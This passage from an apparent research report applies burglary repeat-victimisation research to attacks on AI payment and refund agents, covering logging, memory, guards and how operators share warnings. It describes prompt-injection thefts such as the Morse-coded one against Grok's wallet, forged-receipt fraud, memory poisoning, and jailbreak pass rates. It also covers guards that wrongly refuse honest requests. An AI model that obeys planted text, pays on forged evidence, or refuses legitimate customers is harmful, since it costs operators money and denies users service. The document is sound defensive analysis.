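Next, the operator should save the evidence, including the conversation, the pages the agent read, its stored memory and its settings. The operator should do this before any restart or update, which may erase some of it, and quickly, because outsiders control some of the evidence and may delete it, as Grok's attacker did in May 2026. Gijsen and colleagues are working on tools that would automatically capture logs and settings before a restart. The advice to save evidence first rests on common sense and police practice rather than any experiment with agents.

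The third step is to find the cause, ideally by reproducing the breach on an isolated copy of the agent with pretend money. If the attacker's text makes the copy pay, the operator has found at least part of the weakness. If it doesn't, the text may work only occasionally, or the thief may have got in another way, such as through the operator's dashboard, the route aixbt's team reported.

Then the operator should change whatever failed. This step has the best evidence, though none of it comes from deployed agents. The Kirkholt repairs dealt with the routes burglars had used, and Farrell and Pease think blocking the previous method of attack is the most promising way to prevent repeats. In Tensor Trust, changing a breached defence cut the success rate of the same attack family by about 25 percentage points. Farrell and Pease also warn against copying another project's measures without checking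 that they fit. For example, a shop whose agent accepted a forged receipt needs a way to check receipts, even if filtering hidden text worked for another shop.

The fifth step is to replay the attack, along with edited versions of it, against the repaired agent. One failed replay is weak evidence that the repair worked, because many attacks succeed only some of the time. If the attack worked in half of the attempts before the repair, ten failures in a row would be strong evidence of improvement, because an unrepaired agent would produce them only about once in 1,000 times. If it worked in 5% of attempts, an unrepaired agent would produce ten failures in a row 60% of the time, and the operator would need 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The success rate before the repair is therefore worth measuring. The operator should also test some honest requests, because an agent that refuses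 everything will pass every replay.

The operator should save a record of the attack and replay it against the agent after each later update. If Bankr had replayed the March 2025 theft on its rewritten agent, it would probably have discovered that the block on Grok was missing before a thief did.

The operator can restore the agent's spending power in stages. A refund agent that used to approve up to $200 might start again at $20, with a person approving anything larger. This is an analogy with policing, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents. Farrell (1995), in *Preventing Repeat Victimization*, argued for rapid, temporary protection after a crime, and the Huddersfield police patrolled near repeat victims' homes for six weeks. For agents, it seems better to raise the limit after the agent has resisted a certain number of real or staged attacks than after a fixed number of weeks, because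 a month without incident could simply mean that nobody attacked.

Huddersfield's three levels should probably be reversed for agents. The police saved their strongest measures for people burgled three times because they had few cameras and alarms to lend. A spending limit is easy to impose, and waiting for a third breach would leave the agent less protected during the period of greatest danger. An operator can start with the strictest limits after the first breach and keep them for longer after a second or third. Human approval is an exception because people's time is scarce and a review can cost far more than a tiny payment.

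The hidden camera, one of the gold measures, suggests something new for repeat victims. Its counterpart would be a decoy agent that has no real money and records everything the attacker tries.

### What to log

When the Kirkholt project started, police reports on past burglaries were of little help. Even when officers had noted how the burglar got in, the description was too short to analyse, which is one reason the project had to interview so many people. An agent's operator can avoid this problem by recording the right details from the start.

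| What to record | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time of each input and payment | How soon do attackers return? How long did the operator have to respond? |
| The other party and the receiving account | Did the same attacker come back? |
| Full text of the input and where it came from | Was the method the same? Did one web page cause several losses? |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Was the weakness the same? Did an update introduce it? |
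| Tools, permissions and spending limits | What could the attacker have taken? Did a limit stop the payment? |
| Outcome and amount | Was it a breach, a deception or a mistake? Do larger thefts lead to more repeats? |
| Failed attempts | Are attackers still trying? Has the repair worked? |

Two thefts that send money to the same account probably involve the same person or group, but different accounts are only weak evidence of different thieves. The log should also record which model actually responded, even if it was a fallback.

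Blocking an attacker's account can also help to distinguish a flag from a boost. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Repeat Victimization Pattern* advises police that if crimes against a victim continue after the offender's arrest, lasting features of the victim (a flag) are the more likely explanation. For agents, this inference holds only if the blocked attacker has not returned under another name. The text of the later attacks may help to show whether that has happened.

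Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a log because nobody lost anything, but without them the log can't distinguish an effective repair from a drop in attacks. Suppose an agent suffers 10 breaches in the month before a repair and 2 in the month after. If there were 100 attempts in each month, the success rate fell from 10% to 2% and the repair probably helped. If attempts fell from 100 to 20, the success rate is still 10%, and attackers have merely lost interest for now.

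Forrester and colleagues compare judging defences against burglary to blind man's buff, in which the other players call out "warmer" or "colder". Counting only completed burglaries is like playing without those calls, when the blindfolded player knows only whether they are touching someone. A rise in failed attempts, or a change in how burglars try to get in, shows whether the defences are improving.

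An agent often resists an attack without detecting it. It may ignore a hidden instruction without mentioning it, or refuse a refund without recognizing that the person asking was trying to cheat. The operator therefore needs to keep all inputs for a while and search them later for text that resembles known attacks. Any filter that blocks text before it reaches the model should save what it blocked. Grouping identical alerts is fine for the person on duty, but the log should keep each one, or it will miss the quickest repeats, as Gijsen and colleagues' software did.

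Inconsistent records can also hide repeat targeting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives an example in which a typing error turned 591 Telegraph Canyon Road into 599, which would hide a repeat burglary. An operator with several agents should use the same identifier for each customer, receiving account and deployment across all of them. It could also ask every victim about earlier losses, as the Huddersfield police asked about earlier burglaries because their own records missed so many. A user may have already lost money through a competitor's agent, which the operator's logs would not show.

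### How long to keep the log

A short log makes repeat attacks look rarer than they are. Suppose a log covers 90 days, first attacks are spread evenly across it, and each is followed by a second attack exactly 30 days later. If the first attack happens in the last 30 days, the second falls after the log ends, so a researcher will miss the second attack in a third of cases.

A short log also makes repeats look quicker than they are. Suppose half of all second attacks come 7 days after the first and half come 60 days after. A 90-day log contains both attacks in 92% of the quick cases but only 33% of the slow ones. About 73% of the repeats the researcher finds will be quick, although the true figure is 50%.

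An operator who deletes records after 90 days but checks every new breach against the log immediately will do better, spotting all repeats within 90 days but none of the later ones. The two thefts from Grok's wallet were 423 days apart, so even with a one-year log, the second would have looked like a first theft. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends at least three years of data for most crimes. Three years of data cuts the share of 30-day repeats that the researcher misses from a third to 3%.

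An operator does not need to keep everything for three years. It could delete the full text of ordinary sessions after a few months, keep the times, accounts, amounts and version numbers for longer, and retain the full text only for confirmed or suspected attacks. The main loss would be the text of old failed attempts that nobody had recognised as attacks.

### Privacy, secrets and the law

Text logs take up little storage. If a session produces 100 kilobytes of text and an agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, a year's log is 365 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Agents that operate a computer through the screen need much more storage if their screenshots are logged. With 50 one-megabyte screenshots per session, the same agent would fill 500 gigabytes a day, so its operator might save screenshots only from sessions that involved a payment or an alert.

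Privacy is a bigger concern, because the full input to a purchasing agent may include its user's address, emails and medical purchases. Logs can also contain card numbers, passwords and wallet keys. A thief who steals such a log could rob every user in it without tricking any agent. Before saving the text, the operator should replace each secret with a code that stays the same each time the secret appears. Investigators could then tell that two sessions involved the same card without seeing its number.

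The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so an operator there must be able to justify a long retention period. But the EU's AI Act requires providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act's high-risk list includes judging people's creditworthiness but not ordinary shopping or refunds. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most uses on the list. An operator whose agent decides who gets credit should check which date now applies.

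Payment card companies have their own security standard, PCI DSS, which they enforce through contracts. It requires businesses that handle card data to keep audit logs for 12 months, and it forbids them to store a card's security code after the bank authorises the payment. The logs mainly show who had access to card data, so a company could comply fully and still have no record of the text that tricked its agent.

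### Tampering, and text that is still dangerous

An attacker who controls an agent may try to make it delete the evidence. The simplest protection is to send each record straight to storage that the agent can add to but not change. The operator could still alter its own log, which matters if the operator and a customer disagree about who should bear a loss.

*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a shared timeline of events that would make changes to records detectable. For every event, such as an authorisation or a payment, a company's software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Every 60 seconds, the software combines the new fingerprints in pairs and keeps combining the results until only one remains, which it publishes on a blockchain. If the company later edits a record, the fingerprints no longer combine to give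 the published one. The details of each event stay in the company's own storage.

In a laptop test with made-up events, combining 50,000 fingerprints took only 47 milliseconds. Publishing on the main Ethereum blockchain costs about $1.50 each time by Srivastava's estimate, or $2,160 a day if done once a minute. Secondary networks built on Ethereum would cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. A small shop could also publish just once a day, but it would then have up to a day to alter a record unnoticed.

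The proposal has two weaknesses that matter for studying repeat attacks. A company could hide a breach by never recording it, and the proposal could not detect the omission. It also cannot stop a company from losing or deleting the details of an attack, and researchers cannot learn how the attack worked from a fingerprint alone.

A log of attacks is also dangerous to any AI model that reads it. Operators will want to use models to read these logs, because nobody can read 10,000 sessions a day. But an instruction that fooled one model may fool another, even if it is labeled "suspected attack". In the mildest case, the model would add irrelevant text to the incident report. In a worse one, it would classify a theft as an approved payment or raise the agent's spending limit. The model that reads the log should therefore not be able to move money, change settings or edit records, and a person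 should check the original text before acting on the model's conclusions.

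## What an agent should remember

Suppose a thief sends a forged receipt for a kettle to a shop's refund agent on Monday and gets $150. On Thursday the thief sends the same receipt again. An agent without memory doesn't recognize the thief and is as easy to fool as before. The operator's log records Monday's refund, but agents don't normally read the log.

An agent that remembers a theft could prevent a second one. That memory also gives attackers something new to corrupt or steal, so it matters where it is stored and who can change it.

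### Four places to store a lesson

| Place | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current session | The operator, the user and anyone whose text the agent reads | Until the session ends | The attacker starts a new session |
| The agent's stored notes | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | In later sessions, when the software retrieves a note | The software misses a useful note, or the agent saves a false one |
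| A record outside the model | The operator's staff and software | Before each payment | The check doesn't cover a new trick, or the record is wrong |
| The model's training | The developer, and indirectly anyone whose text gets into the training data | In every response | It changes slowly, and nobody can edit a single lesson |

The easiest way to stop the thief with the kettle receipt would be to keep a record outside the model. The shop's software could save the number of every refunded receipt and refuse to refund the same one twice. Persuasion wouldn't help the thief, because the check only compares numbers. A forged receipt with a new number would still get through unless the software also looked for the purchase in the shop's sales records.

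*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that fixed rules enforced outside the model have stopped nearly all attacks in benchmark tests, but that attackers who adapt to such defences have repeatedly beaten them.

Training can improve every copy of a model at once, but a shop that has just been robbed can't get the model retrained within days. The agent can update its own notes much faster, though it may not follow a lesson it has written down. The Project Vend shopkeeper could take notes and still went back to giving out discount codes.

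### Experiments with stored attacks

Most tests of memory as a defence use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. These tests don't measure theft from agents, but the task is similar because the software has to recognise a new version of an old attack without turning away honest people.

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang et al., 2026) describes a guard that screens each request before the agent acts on it. Each entry in the guard's memory describes a method of attack, the conditions for refusing a request and the conditions for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. When a request arrives, the software retrieves the closest entries. A language model discards the irrelevant ones, then allows or refuses the request.

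The test of the guard used 176 harmful tasks, each disguised in turn by six jailbreak methods, and 176 similar but harmless tasks. The memory came from 32 other pairs of tasks. The table gives averages across the six methods. Three of the guards use memory, including the one from *AGrail* (2025), which stores a list of safety checks and revises it during use.

| Guard | Uses memory | Harmful tasks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
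|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 98% | 0% |
| TrustAgent | No | 6% | 80% |
| ShieldAgent | No | 21% | 53% |
| GuardAgent | Yes | 22% | 53% |
| AGrail | Yes | 42% | 31% |
| Membrane | Yes | 30% | 10% |

TrustAgent let the fewest harmful tasks through, but it also refused four in five honest requests, which would drive away a shop's customers. Membrane had the best balance between blocking harmful tasks and allowing honest ones. It was weakest against persuasion, which a refund fraudster is likely to use, and let 53% of those harmful tasks through.

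When Choi and colleagues removed the stored conditions for refusing and allowing requests, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 6% to about 20% in a slightly broader set of tests, while the share of harmful tasks let through fell from 26% to 19%. A memory that contains only attacks may therefore make an agent suspicious of anyone who resembles an attacker.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the guard could learn while in use. They left one jailbreak method out of its memory, then sent it a stream of tasks disguised by that method, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. By the end of the stream, the average share of harmful tasks let through was 20%, compared with 44% for a guard that could not learn. The learning guard also refused more harmless tasks, 14% compared with 6%.

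A second model reviewed each of the guard's decisions straight away, an advantage a shop would lack. A shop might not discover a forged receipt until it counts its stock weeks later, and by then the thief may have used the receipt many times.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a guard improved as its memory of attack methods grew. Attackers can respond by rewording their prompts. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), replacing words with synonyms let more jailbreaks past a store of known attacks, but the guard's other checks kept overall detection strong.

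### Why a match should not lead to a ban

Suppose 1% of requests to a refund agent are hostile, and a stored pattern matches 60% of hostile requests and 0.5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are hostile, and 60 of those match. Of the 9,900 honest requests, about 50 match. About 55% of matches are therefore hostile, compared with 1% of all requests, but nearly half still come from honest customers.

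If each request is for $200, and banning an honest customer costs the shop $300 in future profit, banning everyone who matches would prevent $12,000 of fraud but lose the shop almost $15,000. Paying someone $5 to check each match would cost about $550. Even if the checks caught only half of the fraud, they would save the shop much more than they cost. When nobody is available to check, the agent could pay the first $20 and hold the rest for two days.

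The same match is more likely to be hostile just after a breach, when more attackers may be trying the trick. If 5% of requests are hostile, 86% of matches are hostile, but if the share of hostile requests falls to 0.1%, only 11% of matches are. An operator therefore has good reason to treat matches more strictly for a few weeks after a breach and then relax.

A second match from the same customer is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest customer whose usual way of writing resembles the pattern will match every time. The chance that a customer is hostile after two matches in a row is therefore lower than the 99% it would be if matches were independent.

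Even a guard that does well in tests can be wrong about most of the people it refuses. If 1% of requests were hostile, only about 7% of the requests refused by a guard with Membrane's average error rates would be hostile. The real figure would probably be higher, because Choi and colleagues chose harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones, and most refund requests do not resemble harmful ones.

### False memories

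Memory can also turn one attack into many losses. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely describes a user's preference for where to forward invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that saved the preference might leak every invoice from then on. A list of the losses would look like repeat targeting even though there was only one attack.

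*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents and treats this kind of persistence as one of seven stages in an attack on an AI system. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* cites a case of such persistence in which manipulated context redirected funds in a deployed crypto agent.

Yang and colleagues put hostile text into one session and observed what agents did in later ones. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, to different degrees. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five agent designs on four models, using emails and calendar invitations that contained false information. The agents stored the information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

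Agents' software often adds stored notes to the model's main instructions at the start of a session, and models give those instructions more weight than text from a web page. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) explains that a false note therefore gets past defences designed for web pages and other outside text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more notes helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

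Screening an agent's memory helps a lot. Torres and colleagues had a model score each item on criteria including its source and potential for harm before the agent could save it. A second check screened saved notes before the agent read them. With the strictest settings, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on a fourth, much smaller one. The agents were almost as useful as before on most models.

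Harmful text can also spread between agents through files they reread every session. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found that a one-paragraph warning cut this spread to near zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026).

An agent may save a harmful memory even if no attacker plants it. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested agents with malicious requests from another agent. The tested agents went along with 40% of attacks when they had no relevant memory, 6% when they remembered a similar attack failing and 81% when they remembered one succeeding. An agent that unknowingly pays a fraudulent refund would probably remember it as a success. That memory would make a second theft easier, even if the thief remembered nothing from the first.

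Attackers could also use false memories to get honest customers refused. Choi and colleagues wrote false entries directly into Membrane's memory until those entries made up a fifth of it. The guard let through hardly any more attacks, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 11% to 32%. Giving unverified entries a tenth of the normal weight brought refusals back to 11%.

### Stolen memories

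Thieves already steal agents' memory files. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported in February that malware was copying them, along with signing keys and other credentials, from computers running OpenClaw. The files contained information on how users think, work and interact.

A thief who reads a purchasing agent's notes might learn which shops its owner trusts and that the owner never checks payments under $50. A list of known attacks would also help the thief by showing which ones to avoid. The agent doesn't need most of this in its notes. The operator can keep spending limits and attack patterns in a separate system that returns only "allow" or "hold", although a patient attacker could still learn something from the responses.

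### People, methods and weaknesses

A list of suspected attackers is most useful when one attack leads the same person to try again. It doesn't help against new attackers, or against a returning thief who has opened a new account. New wallet addresses are free. Bank accounts and delivery addresses are harder to replace, so they make better entries, but an honest customer may share a delivery address with a thief.

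Remembering methods helps when an attack spreads from one person to another, as it did in Tensor Trust. A stored method can catch a stranger's first attempt and may also catch related attacks. When Choi and colleagues built Membrane's memory from a single jailbreak method, it kept an average of 88% of its score against the other methods. A new method may still get through if it is unlike the stored ones, as Katherine Long's forged board minutes were unlike the Soviet vending machine ploy.

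The best response to a flag is for the agent to remember its own weaknesses, because anyone can exploit a lasting weakness. If the refund agent can't tell whether a receipt is real, blocking one thief or one receipt won't stop the next forgery. The lesson should lead to a repair, such as connecting the agent to the shop's sales records, not just a reminder to be careful.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, automated this kind of repair. Their software collects an agent's failures, works out which part of its defences was responsible and rewrites that part. Attacks it had not seen during development succeeded 1% to 15% of the time, depending on the type of attack, compared with 13% to 66% against defences that people had written. The agent still completed at least 92% of ordinary tasks.

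Remembering people or methods mainly reduces the follow-on rate n in the repeat-risk formula. Repairing a weakness reduces the baseline b(i) and usually n as well, because a returning thief needs the weakness as much as a stranger does. An operator should therefore repair weaknesses first and use its memory of people and methods against attacks it can't yet prevent. The list of unrepaired weaknesses is more valuable to a thief than a record of people or methods, so it should stay out of the agent's notes.

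### Expiry, correction and appeal

Nobody seems to have tested how long an agent should treat a customer as suspicious. A mark against a customer should probably expire fairly soon, since the risk of a repeat is usually highest in the first few weeks and a mistaken mark harms the customer for as long as it lasts. A shop could lower a customer's refund limit for 30 days after a match and extend the lower limit only if an employee confirms the fraud.

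Attack patterns need to expire too, because each one adds false matches. If each pattern independently matches 0.05% of honest requests, 10 patterns match about 0.5% of them and 100 match about 4.9%. If 1% of all requests are hostile, only 16% of the requests that match would be hostile, even if the 100 patterns caught 90% of hostile requests. An operator could stop checking live requests against a pattern once the attack no longer works on the repaired agent, but should keep the attack to retest the agent after updates.

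Mistakes are easier to correct in some kinds of memory than others. People can read Membrane's entries and delete them one at a time, which they can't do with what a model learned in training. Each entry should include its date, its source and the evidence for it, so that a reviewer can judge whether it was ever justified.

Deleting a false note may not remove the false information, because Yang and colleagues found that an agent can copy it into new notes in later sessions. The operator could record which notes the agent had read when it wrote each new one, or restore a copy of the memory from before the attack and lose everything added since. Adding a correction beside the false note is a poor substitute for removing it. In Han's tests, agents that remembered both a success and a failure went along with about 42% of attacks, compared with 6% for those that remembered only the failure.

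A customer can't appeal against a mark they don't know about, so the shop should tell them that their refund is on hold, when to expect a decision and how to reach a person. It doesn't have to reveal which pattern they matched. The agent shouldn't decide the appeal, because that would give a thief another chance to persuade it. Staff can compare the claim with the shop's own records, which are harder to forge than a receipt.

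In the European Union, the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. They can also ask for a person to review some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A two-day delay to a kettle refund probably doesn't qualify, but a permanent ban from a major marketplace might.

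## Sharing warnings between deployments

A refund agent that remembers a forged receipt protects only its own shop. If the thief takes the receipt to another shop with the same agent, that shop will have no record of the forgery unless somebody has warned it. Research on near repeats suggests first warning the operators whose deployments most resemble the one just breached.

### Warning the neighbours

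The Kirkholt project asked the immediate neighbours of a burgled household to look out for burglars. Farrell and Pease describe this "cocoon watch" as a small-scale neighbourhood watch. It was mainly meant to protect the burgled home, but the neighbours also learned from it that a burglar was working nearby. Nobody knows how much it reduced burglary by itself, because the project combined it with repairs and other measures.

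*Micro-Level Policing for Preventing Near Repeat Residential Burglary* (Groff and Taniguchi, 2018) tested warnings without the repairs, using a randomised trial with the police in Baltimore County, Maryland, and Redlands, California. After a burglary, software drew a zone of a block or two around the home and randomly assigned it to either warnings or ordinary policing. In the warned zones, uniformed volunteers went door to door telling residents that homes on their street were at much higher risk for the next week. They gave security tips, offered to inspect residents' homes and left a card if nobody answered.

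The table combines the results from both places.

| Weeks after the first burglary | Further burglaries in 190 warned zones | Further burglaries in 185 other zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 |
| 12 | 17 | 17 |

The results from the first two weeks look promising but are based on very few burglaries. The published standard deviations imply that the ten burglaries in the other zones hit only seven of those zones. A split at least as uneven as seven zones to two happens by chance about 18% of the time. By four weeks the totals were equal. The early gap may have been luck, or residents may have been careful for two weeks and then relaxed, so that the warnings only postponed burglaries.

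Groff and Taniguchi found no statistically significant reduction within the zones in either place over any period. Their later journal article, *Using Citizen Notification To Interrupt Near-Repeat Residential Burglary Patterns* (2019), reports "limited evidence" that the warnings worked.

They think the most likely reason is that there was so little to prevent. Judging by the other zones, the warned zones would probably have had about 10 further burglaries in two weeks without the warnings. The volunteers spoke to residents or left cards about 8,200 times, or roughly 800 times for each burglary that a perfect warning would have prevented.

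The warnings were also slow and easy to ignore. Volunteers took an average of one day to respond to a request in Baltimore County and 2.6 days in Redlands, and some victims took days to discover the burglary. In a survey that only 6% of residents answered, 56% of respondents did not remember a warning. Among those who remembered one and took some action, 80% were more careful about locking up, but only 12% had installed security devices.

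Warnings about agents will probably avoid some of these problems. A message can reach thousands of operators in seconds, and their software can lower a spending limit automatically, whereas a burglary victim has to buy a lock. Attacks may still take a long time to discover. Since advice alone did little for burglary victims, a warning should include an action that the recipient can take immediately.

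The repeat-risk formula roughly shows how much the speed of a warning matters. Suppose each breach directly triggers an average of 0.5 further breaches at other deployments, after exponentially distributed delays averaging 24 hours. A warning that arrives d hours after a breach can affect only the follow-on breaches that haven't happened yet, a share of e^(−d/24). Suppose also that warnings reach half of the deployments at risk and stop 80% of the attacks there.

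Without warnings, 100 initial breaches lead to 200 in total. Warnings that arrive after an hour cut the follow-on rate n to 0.31 and the total to about 145. If they take a day, the total is about 174, and if they take a week, they make almost no difference.

### Companies that kept their lists to themselves

Even companies that could easily warn one another may choose not to. For example, banks hire "takedown" companies to get fake copies of their websites removed. Each takedown company has its own ways of finding fake sites and comes across many that imitate banks it doesn't work for.

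Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, collected six months of lists of fake sites from several sources, including two takedown companies, and monitored how long each site stayed up. The two companies did not share their lists, so one could know about a site imitating the other's client while the company responsible for removing it did nothing. Moore says in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that the company hired to remove pages imitating its client banks was unaware of more than a third of them.

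*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them and two days longer when it learned late. The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The figure is rough and doesn't measure actual losses. It may be too high, because a site that one company missed may have reached fewer people than most. But it covers only two companies' lists, and several other companies were in the business. The delays were clearest for the banks that criminals attacked most often.

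Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a rival takedown company, objected that finding fake sites is expensive. He argued that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give their lists to weaker competitors, and that banks would then be worse protected.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore and Clayton proposed a club whose members would share lists of phishing sites and pay each other finder's fees. Suppose company A finds 200 sites imitating B's client that B missed, and B finds 100 that A missed. B would pay A for the difference of 100 sites. The club would plant a few fake entries in the shared list to catch members who copied from it and claimed to have found the sites themselves.

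The companies were still refusing to share in 2009, according to a follow-up quoted by Threatpost. Antivirus companies also compete, but they have shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s, so competition alone doesn't explain the refusal. Moore and Clayton thought the banks could force the companies to share because the banks were paying them. Large companies that buy AI agents have similar power and could require their suppliers to share warnings.

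### Which deployments are neighbours

Two deployments can resemble each other in several ways, and different people can see each one.

| What they share | What could spread between them | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Text that overrides the operator's instructions | The model provider |
| Instructions | A trick that exploits a gap in the refund or purchase rules | A vendor that supplies both agents |
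| Tools | An attack on a flaw in a tool | The tool's maker |
| Payment protocol | A way to redirect a payment or use an authorisation twice | The payment company |
| Operator | Theft with a stolen password or key | The operator |

Nobody is well placed to see all five. A provider that runs the model for its customers receives their instructions and tool descriptions with each request, but its contracts may limit how it can use them. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer sees nothing. Thieves can also recognise some similarities, for example when two shops' chat windows carry the same vendor's logo.

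These features are only proxies for whether the same attack works. Replaying the attack on an isolated copy of each deployment measures this most directly. If it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts on one and in none on another, the first operator needs the warning more urgently, even if the second uses the same model.

Until someone has run those tests, how well defended the breached agent was is a useful guide to how widely to share the warning. A breach of a well-defended agent justifies a wider warning, because such attacks transferred well to other models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

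### Four ways to send a warning

| Channel | Speed | Coverage | Incentive to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Minutes, once it knows of the attack | Everyone who uses its models, whatever their industry | Wants its customers to be safe, but a warning advertises a weakness in its product |
| Payment network | Seconds to block a known recipient, but longer if it has to wait for a complaint | Agents on any model that pay through the network | Strong when the network's members bear the loss, weaker when customers do |
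| Industry exchange | Hours or days if staff check each report | Members only | Members benefit from others' reports even if they contribute none |
| Public incident database | Days to months | Anyone, including thieves | Little reward for the victim |

These ratings are judgements based on how each channel works, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly the channels carry a warning about an agent. The channels also provide information about different parts of an attack. A model provider may have the text that persuaded the agent to pay but not know whether the payment was fraudulent, while a payment network knows where the money went but not what persuaded the agent to send it. The model provider can also add a filter without waiting for its customers to read a warning.

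### What organisations share in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the most developed arrangement among model providers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks and other hostile inputs), threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

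Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). But the Forum focuses on the most serious risks from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, so a $200 refund theft may not be a priority. The six companies in the sharing pilot were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot did not include xAI, whose chatbot was involved in two of the best-documented thefts from an agent, or any dedicated shop or wallet company. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next.

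Payment networks share more information about people and accounts than about methods. Mastercard, for example, has long kept a list of merchants whose banks closed their accounts for reasons such as fraud. A bank that checks the list could refuse an account to a seller that had cheated agents, but it would not learn what the seller's pages contained.

Crypto companies have two groups for sharing threat information, SEAL-ISAC and Crypto ISAC. Both mostly cover ordinary threats to the industry, such as phishing and stolen keys. The wallet addresses and fake websites that such groups circulate could help trace money stolen from an agent, but an attacker could get past a list of known addresses by using a new one.

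The United States government has planned an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) since 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the White House asked three federal bodies to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, an official at CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). CISA had already published a playbook for voluntary sharing of information on AI security, which it announced in January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

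Two later federal projects have a different focus. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group for sharing information about software flaws that AI systems discover, rather than about attacks on AI agents. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) describes a task force that President Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible part in the task force.

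The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) was the closest match to what agents' operators need, but it was still a proposal in August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the plans, made by a group of more than 120 technology organisations. The exchange would accept confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly, and publish detection rules and reusable tests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected the near-miss reports to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes failed attacks.

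Public databases are more useful for research than for urgent warnings. The AI Incident Database includes the second theft from Grok's wallet, but the theft was over by the time it was recorded. The entry could still have helped anyone whose agent obeyed another agent's posts in the same way.

### Whether to share the attack text

Operators' interests conflict most sharply over sharing the exact text of an attack. An operator that has the text can replay it against its own agent to find out whether the agent is vulnerable and to check that a repair works, but anyone who receives the text can also use it in an attack. With only a description, such as "the attacker pretends to be a supervisor", the operator has to write its own version, which may be weaker than the original.

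Chen and colleagues studied breaches in the game Tensor Trust whose victims returned within a week. Victims tested the successful attack, or an edited version, on their own defence in 42% of cases and used it against another player in 45%. Honest operators will probably attack others this way far less often, so the danger of sharing the attack text comes mainly from recipients who are already attackers, or from anyone who leaks it to them.

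Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether describing an attack's technique is safer than sharing its full text. Their data give this idea some support. Compared with a failed attack, a successful one raised the chance that its victim would reuse the exact text by 7.3 percentage points, but raised the chance that the victim would use a different text from the same family by only 2.6 points. These victims had the full text, so a description alone would probably lead to even less imitation.

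Withholding the text of an attack achieves little if attackers already have it. Anyone can read an instruction on a public web page, so a warning should usually identify the page. By contrast, only the thief and the shop may know what the thief typed into a refund chat. There is also some evidence that publicity can help defenders, since hacked sites on the public PhishTank list had slightly fewer further break-ins than unlisted ones.

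An exchange could instead send a signature, which lets software recognise the attack without showing it to the recipient. A simple fingerprint of the whole text is useless if the attacker changes one letter. Chen and colleagues' way of grouping attack texts would be harder to evade. They compared the sets of five-character strings in two texts. If A and B are those sets, the similarity is:

J(A, B) = number of strings in both ÷ number of strings in either

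A 200-character text contains 196 overlapping five-character strings. If they are all different, changing one letter in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 191 of 201 distinct strings, a similarity of 95%. Ten widely spaced changes reduce the similarity to 146 out of 246, or 59%. A translation into Morse code, like the one used in the theft from Grok's wallet, would reduce it to almost zero.

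A signature can reveal the text of the attack even if each string in it is scrambled. There are only about 14 million possible strings of five letters or spaces, so a computer can try them all, and someone who recovered every string could piece the text together from the overlaps. The exchange should therefore send only a small sample of the scrambled strings, which is enough to estimate the similarity.

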